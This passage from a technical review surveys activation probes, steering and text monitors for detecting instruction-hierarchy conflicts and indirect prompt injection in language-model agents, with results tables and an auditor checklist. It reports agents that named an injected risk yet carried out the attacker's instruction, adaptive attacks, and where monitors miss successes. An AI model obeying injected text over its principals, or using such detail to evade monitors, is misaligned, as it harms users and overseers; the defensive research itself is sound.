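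| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts, Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts, Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Caught minus missed, layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Caught minus missed, layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Caught minus missed, layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
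| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The medical concepts did no better than random ones. Intervening on the autoencoder's features changed no verdicts. Basu and colleagues attribute this to later layers compensating, but without a feature known to work under the same procedure, they can't rule out that the intervention was too weak. Only steering along the difference between caught and missed hazards gave a clear net gain, and its best setting left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. The researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at that strength. The published results also omit new false alarms on harmless cases, so they don't show whether the steered model recognised hazards better or just recommended urgent care more often.

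None of the interventions used the probe's direction. The most successful one used a direction that had a cosine of 0.50 with the direction separating hazardous from harmless cases. The results show that correcting the errors was hard, but not whether the model uses the information that the probe reads.

### Errors that a probe finds too late

A second medical study, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026), has stronger controls. Liu tested Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions and defined *overthinking* as a wrong answer after long reasoning on a question that the model answers correctly in at least 60% of sampled attempts. A probe at the end of the reply distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class. Liu calls the 71.6% figure balanced accuracy in the abstract, but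 gives the balanced accuracy as 62.3% in the body of the paper.

Liu tried 29 settings of linear steering, including steering along the probe's own direction, on up to 1,273 test questions. None reliably improved accuracy. In three conditions that Liu examined closely, steering changed between 38% and 56% of answers, and the same code also worked for steering along a refusal direction. A software fault or a negligible push is therefore unlikely to explain the failure.

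Erasing the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while erasing ten random directions raised it by an average of 0.3. The model seems to use something along this direction. If the direction only marked errors, erasing it should not lower accuracy. Liu found that it overlapped heavily with a general difference between correct and incorrect answers, and suggests that it also carries information needed to solve the problem. The refusal direction had almost no such overlap, which may be why steering with it worked well.

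Some probes can also read a signal too late for it to affect the reply. A probe for overthinking scored only 54.4% at the end of the question, before any reasoning, compared with 50% for guessing. The signal was stronger once the reasoning was complete, but by then the error had already happened. The best probe for instruction conflicts on Qwen2.5-7B has the same limitation, because it reads the last generated token, and even a perfect signal there cannot change the reply before it.

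Liu trained a small nonlinear network to adjust the activations, which raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers and making 104 correct answers wrong. Changing the activations could therefore correct some errors, though using a fixed direction could not. Even without steering, a probe could help decide which answers to withhold.

### Separation and steering across concepts

Despite these failures, separation and steering appear to be related. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering is more reliable on datasets whose positive and negative examples are further apart in the activations. This held for separation along either the mean difference or a trained classifier's direction. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar relationship across several model families but describes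 it as a correlation, not a cause.

Both studies steered with the mean difference and compared different concepts or datasets, whereas the Llama experiment compared different directions for the same conflicts. Good separation can therefore suggest that a concept is easy to steer, but it doesn't necessarily show which direction steers it best.

Steering a model along a learned direction sometimes changes its behaviour. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes a direction for correct answers, fitted on 200 questions and tested on 617 others. On Qwen2-7B, accuracy differed by 9.1 percentage points between the strongest push towards correct answers and the strongest push away from them. Pushing along a random direction or one perpendicular to the learned direction had no significant effect. The result shows that steering along the learned direction can raise accuracy, lower it, or both. But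 the 9.1 points are not a gain over the unsteered model, and much of the difference could come from making the model less accurate.

The best method for computing a direction also depends on the behaviour, so the mean difference is not always the best choice for steering. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio compared directions on Llama-3.1-8B after scaling them so that one unit of strength closed the gap between the two groups' averages. For deception and for awareness of high stakes, logistic regression detected the behaviour best and the mean difference steered best. The pattern reversed for sycophancy, the behaviour closest to siding with the user in an instruction conflict. They attribute the reversal partly to the data.

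### Finding influential directions

Two studies from 2026 tried to predict which directions will work by examining how the rest of the model processes them. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, used the logit lens to measure how often each layer's activations already gave the correct next word. Across 24 pairs of concepts, the highest value at any layer predicted how well steering would work, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.91 on five models. (A value of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical.)

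In the small model Gemma-2-2B, a trained probe classified concepts with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering at early layers had no effect. At layer 22, where the correct word had begun to appear in the logit lens output, Billa could steer a sentence about Big Ben from London to Paris, but the same kind of steering at the middle layer had no effect.

According to Billa, steering succeeds when the added direction raises the target word's score after passing through the model's final scoring weights. Gendered pronouns are one exception. The direction correctly favoured "she", but the word already had a probability of about 0.4, which left little room for improvement. The tests also involved single words, so formats that extend over a whole reply may need a different measure. In Billa's data, the logit lens usually detected nothing in the first 70–80% of a model's layers, but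 the instruction-conflict experiment succeeded at layer 12 of 32.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer a more general account. For a small step along **v**, they express the change in the probability of a concept's words as a product:

change ≈ σ(*J***v**) × σ(**r**) × corr(**r**, *J***v**).

Here *J***v** lists how the step changes each token's output score, and **r** contains 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for the rest. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. Shafran and Geva call the factors *capacity*, *responsiveness* and *alignment*. Capacity is how much the step affects the output at all, responsiveness is how much room the context leaves for the concept, and alignment is whether the effect favours the concept's words.

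Suppose a step raises the score of an opening brace by 1 and leaves all other scores unchanged. If the brace has a probability of 0.1, then both standard deviations are 0.3 and the correlation is 1, so the predicted gain in its probability is 0.09. If the brace starts at 0.001, the predicted gain is only about 0.001. A low starting probability might explain why steering failed to produce JSON when the developer wanted it and the user wanted prose. Measuring the brace's probability before steering would test this.

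In experiments on four models and 50 concepts, Shafran and Geva found that low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. With low alignment, steering could suppress the concept it was supposed to promote. Sensitivity to small changes was typically concentrated in 23 to 47 of the thousands of dimensions, and these varied with the context. The direction that best promoted a concept in one context often did little in another, which is a problem for any method that adds the same vector in every context.

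They then trained *causal probes*, which are restricted to directions that strongly affect the output. The restriction lowered median detection accuracy from 93.8% to 90.4% but improved median steering scores by 17% on Llama-3.1-8B and by as much as 118% on Gemma-2-9B. Ordinary probes had evidently relied in part on differences that have little effect on the rest of the model. Causal probes often steered only about as well as the plain mean difference, so their main advantage is that one direction can be used for both detection and steering.

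Even a causal probe for instruction conflicts would show only what can influence the reply. To test what Llama-3.1-8B normally uses, researchers could erase the outcome direction in trials that the developer wins without steering. If the user then won many of those trials, and erasing random directions did not have this effect, that would show that the model depends on something along the outcome direction. Swapped versions of each conflict would show whether the erasure weakened the developer's instructions in general or only in particular formats.

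## What a monitor built on such signals can do

A warning can be useful even if the model never relies on the signal behind it. But the operator needs to know what event the warning indicates, whether it comes early enough to act on, and how often it will be wrong.

### What an alarm means and when it must sound

In the earlier example, the developer wants JSON and the user wants prose. An alarm on a presence signal means that the input contains a conflict. The alarm is correct even if the model then writes JSON, so it is a good reason to look closer or to remind the model of the developer's rule, but a poor reason to block the reply. An alarm on an outcome signal predicts that the model will write prose, which would violate the developer's rule. A precedence signal raises no alarm by itself, because it should always indicate JSON in this conflict. It matters only when it doesn't match the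 reply or a forecast of the reply.

Operators rarely need to compare the model's ranking of the developer and the user with the forecast of which one it will obey to catch violations. Under the hierarchy the developer should win, so a forecast that the user will win is enough. The comparison is more useful for deciding how to retrain the model. If the model ranks the two parties wrongly, it has to learn the correct ranking. If it ranks them correctly and still obeys the user, it needs training that ties its replies to the ranking.

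None of the studies of instruction conflicts has produced a precedence probe that could support such a comparison. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) describes suitable training data for questions of fact. In each pair of sycophancy examples, the user states a claim and the assistant agrees, and the two examples differ only in the words that make the claim true or false. A probe therefore can't succeed by detecting agreement. The probe's error fell steadily as the models grew, as it did on the paper's five other tasks. However, Wu and Wei wrote the assistant's agreement themselves, so the probe shows what is readable when a model processes text that agrees with a falsehood. This may differ from what is readable when the model generates the agreement itself.

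How early a monitor must flag a problem depends on what the operator wants to prevent. To stop a reply before it begins, the monitor must read the model's signals at the end of the prompt, as the probe on Llama-3.1-8B did. If an agent reasons before calling a tool, a reading taken during the reasoning is early enough to stop the call. A reading at the end of the reply helps only if the operator withholds the text until the monitor has finished. Once the reply is complete, a program like those that scored the 41 conflicts may be able to check it directly.

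### Exposure to an attack and success of the attack

Prompt injection provides the clearest comparison of presence and outcome signals. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports probes on eight open-weight models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, working as agents in AgentDojo. The probes read the residual stream just before each agent turn. Their main label was exposure, meaning that the latest tool result contained an injection, whether or not the agent obeyed it. The probe at each model's best layer reached an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979 on applications, attacks and system prompts that were all absent from training.

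For Qwen3-8B, they also trained probes on two other labels:

| Label | AUROC on new settings |
|---|---|
| The latest tool result contains an injection | 0.959–0.976 |
| An injection has appeared somewhere earlier | 0.874–0.932 |
| The attack eventually succeeds | 0.825–0.891 |

Success was harder to predict than exposure, though predictions were still well above chance. The success label describes how the whole task ended, so several randomly sampled steps can occur between the reading and the outcome. The randomness of those steps, rather than a weaker signal, may therefore explain part of the gap.

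Without matched negatives, an AUROC near 0.97 for exposure is weak evidence that a probe detects the injection itself. Dong and colleagues looked for shortcuts by comparing AUROC in training with AUROC on new settings, and found that the gap narrowed as they added training data. But this test would miss a shortcut that works equally well in both. In the same benchmark, Kale and Vishwanath found that text lengths and position in the conversation work almost as well in new applications as in familiar ones.

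Exposure signals are also weak evidence of how a model will behave. Attacks succeeded in 24.1% of injected tasks for Qwen3-8B and 0.4% for the much larger GLM-5.2, yet exposure was slightly easier to read in Qwen3-8B (0.976 against 0.949). It was almost as easy to read in a version of Qwen3-8B without instruction training (0.964). A probe on Qwen3-8B also worked about as well on other models' transcripts as those models' own probes did. An operator could therefore monitor a closed model by passing its transcripts through a small open one, but because the reading hardly depends on which model is acting, it mainly reflects the input.

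To find out what happens after a correct alarm, Dong and colleagues took 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had just read an injection and the probe had flagged it. Another model, GPT-5.4, then judged the agent's written reasoning and its next action:

| Reasoning and action | Turns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Named the risk but took no effective defensive action | 298 | 47.0% |
| Did not mention the risk | 196 | 30.9% |
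| Named the risk and acted safely | 140 | 22.1% |

In nearly half of these turns, the model wrote down the danger but failed to act on it. These cases resemble the failures of realization that Kariyappa and Suh found, though a model can name a risk without concluding that it should not follow the injected instruction. The turns also came from the settings where attacks worked best, so the shares don't describe agents in general. The judge saw only the current turn. When it classed a turn as safe, the attack eventually failed 92.9% of the time, but turns classed as safe accounted for under half of the failed attacks.

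Dong and colleagues used the alarm to start the agent's reasoning with a short reminder that it had read untrusted content and should keep to the user's task, rather than to block the agent. On hard test cases, this lowered the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9%. The agent completed 69.1% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 65.6% without any defence and 54.3% when the reminder appeared at every turn. The probe helped by keeping the reminder out of conversations that didn't need it. The probe mattered less for Qwen3.5-27B, where a plain warning attached to every tool result cut successful attacks from 34.6% to 0.1%, with almost the same effect on ordinary tasks as the probe-triggered reminder.

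Dong and colleagues collected 108 runs in which the probe fired and the reminder appeared, but the agent still did what the attacker wanted. In the examples they describe, the agent restated the safety rule and then ignored it in its tool call.

### Five detectors on the same attacks

If presence and outcome are different signals, detectors built for different purposes should give their highest scores to different attacks. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested this with five methods on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. They gave each model 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts with the same layout. Two runs of an AI judge decided whether the model had carried out the injected instruction, which Qwen did in 800 cases and Gemma in 569.

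PIShield is a probe trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones. The Jacobian lens, from Anthropic, translates activations into words that the model might go on to use, and here it served to find concepts related to attacks. Attention Tracker measures how far attention shifts away from the trusted task. A role probe adapted from Ye and colleagues measures how much the untrusted text resembles a system message internally. The fifth method was the exposure probe of Dong and colleagues. The AUROCs against harmless prompts were:

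| Detector | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

On both models, PIShield and the Jacobian lens were better at separating failed attacks from harmless prompts than at separating successful attacks from them, while the other three were better with successful attacks. An operator who relied on PIShield would therefore get the clearest warnings about attacks the model would have resisted anyway. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a model which recognises an attack is more likely to reject it, so signs of recognition are strongest when the attack fails. Attention and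 perceived role may more directly reflect how untrusted text shapes the reply.

This explanation fits the exposure probe less well. It and PIShield were both trained to detect the presence of an injection, and both read the residual stream at or near the end of the prompt, yet they had opposite results. Something else must contribute, perhaps the kind of examples each probe was trained on. An operator can't infer from a detector's training label alone which attacks it will catch.

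The successful attacks may also differ from the failed ones in wording. To get more successes, the researchers replaced some failed attacks with versions that worked, all rewritten using one recipe. These rewrites made up 234 of the 569 successes on Gemma, so a detector could have done well there partly by recognising the recipe's wording. They made up only 53 of the 800 successes on Qwen, where the detectors showed the same pattern, so the recipe is unlikely to fully explain it.

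All of these scores compare attacks with harmless prompts. To forecast violations, a monitor has to separate the attacks that will succeed from those that won't. Gupta and Tembey cite *BASIS* (Qin and colleagues, 2026), which tested this directly. A probe for the presence of an injection had an AUROC of 1.000, but the same score predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707. A probe trained on attack success averaged 0.953 across six models and four tasks, before the model had generated anything. A monitor can therefore predict success quite well in advance if its probe is trained on labels that record outcomes.

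The same mistake is easy to make with instruction conflicts. A monitor trained to detect conflicts between developer and user instructions could give its highest scores when the model internally represents the conflict and is about to follow the developer's instructions.

### How many alarms would be right

Even an accurate outcome probe can raise mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Let *v* be the share of conflicts that end in a violation. Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of violations that trigger the alarm, and specificity, *c*, is the share of compliant replies that don't. The share of alarms that are right is

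*sv* / [*sv* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *v*)].

Suppose a probe with 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity monitors 10,000 conflicts. The table compares a model that violates the hierarchy in 4% of conflicts with one that does so in 90%. These rates are close to those of the most and least obedient models in the 41-conflict experiment.

| | 4% violations | 90% violations |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 400 | 9,000 |
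| True alarms | 388 | 8,730 |
| False alarms | 288 | 30 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 57% | 99.7% |
| Share right if the alarm always sounds | 4% | 90% |

These figures are illustrative. The 97% is based on the probe's balanced accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B, but nobody has shown that a probe would keep that accuracy in deployment or achieve it on an obedient model.

For the obedient model, 43% of the alarms are false, but the probe still helps a lot. A reviewer who reads the 676 flagged conversations finds 388 of the 400 violations, whereas 676 conversations picked at random would contain about 27. For the disobedient model, almost every alarm is right, but flagging every conflict would be right 90% of the time without reading any activations. The absence of an alarm is more informative for this model. The probe raises no alarm in 1,240 conflicts, and the model follows the developer in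 970 of them (78%), compared with 10% of conflicts overall. However, an operator whose model violates the developer's rules in nine conflicts out of ten would do better to replace or retrain it than to monitor each reply.

Most real conversations contain no conflict. If the obedient model's 10,000 conflicts were spread among a million conversations, and the probe also raised alarms on 3% of the other 990,000, that would add 29,700 false alarms. Only about 1.3% of all alarms would be right. The actual false-alarm rate on such conversations is unknown, because the probes were trained and tested only on conflicts. A presence detector could first select the conversations that contain a conflict, but the outcome probe would not be run on any conflicts the detector missed.

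### From a score to an alarm

An operator also has to choose a threshold and decide what counts as one case. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, shows how badly these choices can go wrong. A monitor may take many readings during one agent task, and each reading can raise an alarm. If each harmless reading has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the readings are independent, a task with 10 harmless readings has a 40.1% chance of at least one false alarm, and a task with 20 has a 64.2% chance. The false-alarm rate per reading can therefore badly understate how often harmless tasks are interrupted.

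An operator also needs a minimum amount of data to establish a low false-alarm rate. Suppose the operator sets the threshold at the highest score among *m* harmless tasks. The true false-alarm rate exceeds 5% only if none of those tasks fell in the top 5% of harmless scores, which has probability 0.95<sup>*m*</sup>. That probability is below 5% only when *m* is at least 59. The tasks must also be independent, so 59 readings from one long conversation would not be enough.

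Gao then asked what activations add to the history that an outside observer could read. In each of four settings, one monitor used only the visible text and related data, and another combined these with activations. Thresholds aimed at a false-alarm rate of at most 5%:

| What the monitor predicts | AUROC, history only | AUROC, with activations | Detected, history only | Detected, with activations |
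|---|---|---|---|---|
| The input is high-stakes | 0.940 | 0.957 | 37.8% | 64.2% |
| The model will refuse | 0.899 | 0.935 | 61.3% | 71.9% |
| The agent will carry out an injection | 0.786 | 0.799 | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| A browser agent will fail its task | 0.850 | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

Activations clearly helped in the first two settings. The gain on high-stakes inputs was measured against a fairly weak baseline that used only the words of the input, while the baseline for refusals also included forecasts from a larger language model. Refusal is the closest of the four to a conflict outcome, because the probe reads the activations before the model has chosen whether to refuse. Activations didn't improve detection in the injection setting. For the browser agent, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few to set any threshold.

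The injection setting also shows that a monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss injections. One activation monitor ranked individual attempts with an AUROC of 0.92, but at the 5% threshold it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out an injection. Thresholds meant to allow at most 10% false alarms produced 18.7% to 20.0% on the test cases, which evidently differed from the cases used to set the thresholds. Gao counted ten attempts at each task as one case, so the rates would differ for an agent that tries only once. The test also fell two cases short of the number Gao had required in advance.

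AUROC can fall while detection at a given false-alarm setting improves. For refusals, Gao tried a training method that focused on low false-alarm rates. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% false-alarm setting rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. The result was exploratory, and a similar attempt at 5% made detection worse. The probes for instruction conflicts have published balanced accuracies but no detection rates at a fixed false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how they would perform as alarms.

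### New data, new models and probes in production

A monitor will meet conversations unlike those in its training set, and probes for instruction following seem to cope with this worst. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on Gemma-3-27B for three targets: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply is harmful, and whether a reply does what the user asked. Each probe learned from one kind of conversation and then faced the others:

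| Target | AUROC on other kinds, generated data | AUROC on other kinds, real data |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Instruction followed | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Within a single kind of conversation, the three targets needed similar amounts of data. Across the full range of conversations, a typical instruction probe needed 164 generated examples to reach half of its eventual gain, while probes for the other two targets typically needed 22 each. Checkervarty concludes that examples of one way of failing to follow an instruction do little to help a probe detect the others. The instruction label concerns a user's instruction and a finished reply, so it does not predict who wins a conflict. But the pattern agrees with the poor transfer between categories that Balp-Straffon and colleagues found. Anyone training a conflict monitor should therefore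 collect many kinds of conflict before collecting many examples of each.

Exposure probes transferred better. Dong and colleagues' Qwen3-8B probe reached an AUROC of 0.965 on two other benchmarks, and one trained in English reached 0.940 on a Chinese version of AgentDojo.

A new model normally needs a new probe, because its activations have different coordinates. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid this by describing each activation through its angles to the activations of a few hundred shared reference examples. Every model can process the same references, so a probe trained on one model can be used on another without new labels. On average, transferred probes kept at least 85% of the original probes' advantage over chance. But some transfers failed even though the property was still easy to read in the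 new model. On TruthfulQA, AUROC fell from 0.891 to 0.725. An operator would still need some labelled cases from the new model to check whether the old probe works.

Despite these difficulties, developers already use probes in production. Wu, of the University of Washington, and Wei, of Anthropic, call them "a standard tool for monitoring language models in real time". Kramár and colleagues, whose misuse probes run in production, warn that changes to a model or its deployment can degrade a monitor, according to Bakker and Louizos. Checkervarty reports that the same team found that probes generalise broadly only if their training data are diverse. Cunningham and colleagues (2026) developed a probe for Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks. Wu and Wei say it reads all layers, scores every token, smooths the scores and takes the highest. A monitor could use such a running score to stop a harmful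 reply partway through.

These accounts show that probes use little enough compute and are dependable enough for some large services. But the monitors they describe detect misuse, so the accounts don't show that a probe can predict disobedience. Whether a request is harmful depends largely on its text, while which of two conflicting instructions a model follows also depends on the particular model.

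### Asking the model instead

A monitor can also work entirely in text. Kariyappa and Suh built two such monitors from the model itself, without any training. The *input monitor* runs the model a second time, in parallel with the main run, to check whether the latest message conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction. If it finds a conflict, the system discards the reply in progress and starts again with a warning. The *output monitor* checks a draft reply against the higher-ranked instructions and has the model rewrite it if the draft breaks one.

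The output monitor reduced non-compliance in conflicts over format and wording by 81–99% across Gemma-4-31B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. Even a fixed reminder of the hierarchy helped considerably. Results on safety conflicts were more mixed. Claude sometimes refused to reveal a protected phrase but quoted it in the refusal, and the monitor often accepted these replies.

Both monitors were less effective against attackers who revised their messages after each failure. On GPT-5.3, the input monitor cut successful attacks by 45% and the output monitor by 30%. The input monitor fired in nearly all of the attacks that still succeeded, so the model had received the warning and complied with the attacker anyway. The output monitor fired in far fewer of them, usually because it had classified the draft as acceptable. As with the flagged turns in Qwen3-8B, detecting a problem was often easier than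 getting the model to act on it.

Text monitors suit instruction conflicts because they need no labelled trials, work on models whose activations are inaccessible, and produce explanations for their flags that a reviewer can read. The output monitor also compares the reply with what the hierarchy requires, which is the comparison an operator cares about most. The main drawback of text monitors is that they slow responses. On requests without a conflict, the input monitor increased the median response time by 17% and the output monitor by 48%. In Gao's tests, by contrast, capturing activations added no measurable delay to a single request, though this doesn't include the time needed to run the probe.

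None of these studies tested a probe and a text monitor on the same instruction conflicts, so it is unclear which would catch more violations. The two could also be combined, with the probe choosing which drafts the text monitor reviews. In the illustration with 4% violations, the probe would send 676 of 10,000 conflicts for review, including 388 of the 400 violations. If each review added 48% to the response time, the average delay would be about 3%.

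### Checks before relying on a probe

An auditor could require the following from anyone who offers a probe as a safeguard:

- A description of the labels the probe learned from, the token it reads, and the action its alarm triggers. An alarm that blocks replies needs outcome labels and a reading taken before the reply begins.
- A comparison with a text classifier that reads the system and user messages separately, and with output scores such as the logit margin. All of them should use only what is available at the moment of the probe's reading.
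- False-alarm rates on matched negatives, on conflicts that the developer wins, and on ordinary conversations without a conflict.
- Results on whole conflicts, applications and languages that were absent from training, and against testers who know about the probe and try to evade it. The exposure probes of Dong and colleagues kept an AUROC of at least 0.956 under adaptive attacks, but those attacks did not directly target the probe.
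- A threshold fixed in advance on enough independent tasks, with detection and false-alarm rates per task. The auditor should also see what share of alarms would be right at the violation rate in the operator's own traffic.
- Agreement between individual verdicts under the numerical settings used in service. Khatri found that changes in overall accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.
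- A new test after every update to the model, since further training can change what its activations reveal.
- For any claim that the model knowingly disobeyed, a precedence signal that researchers have validated on trials the user won.
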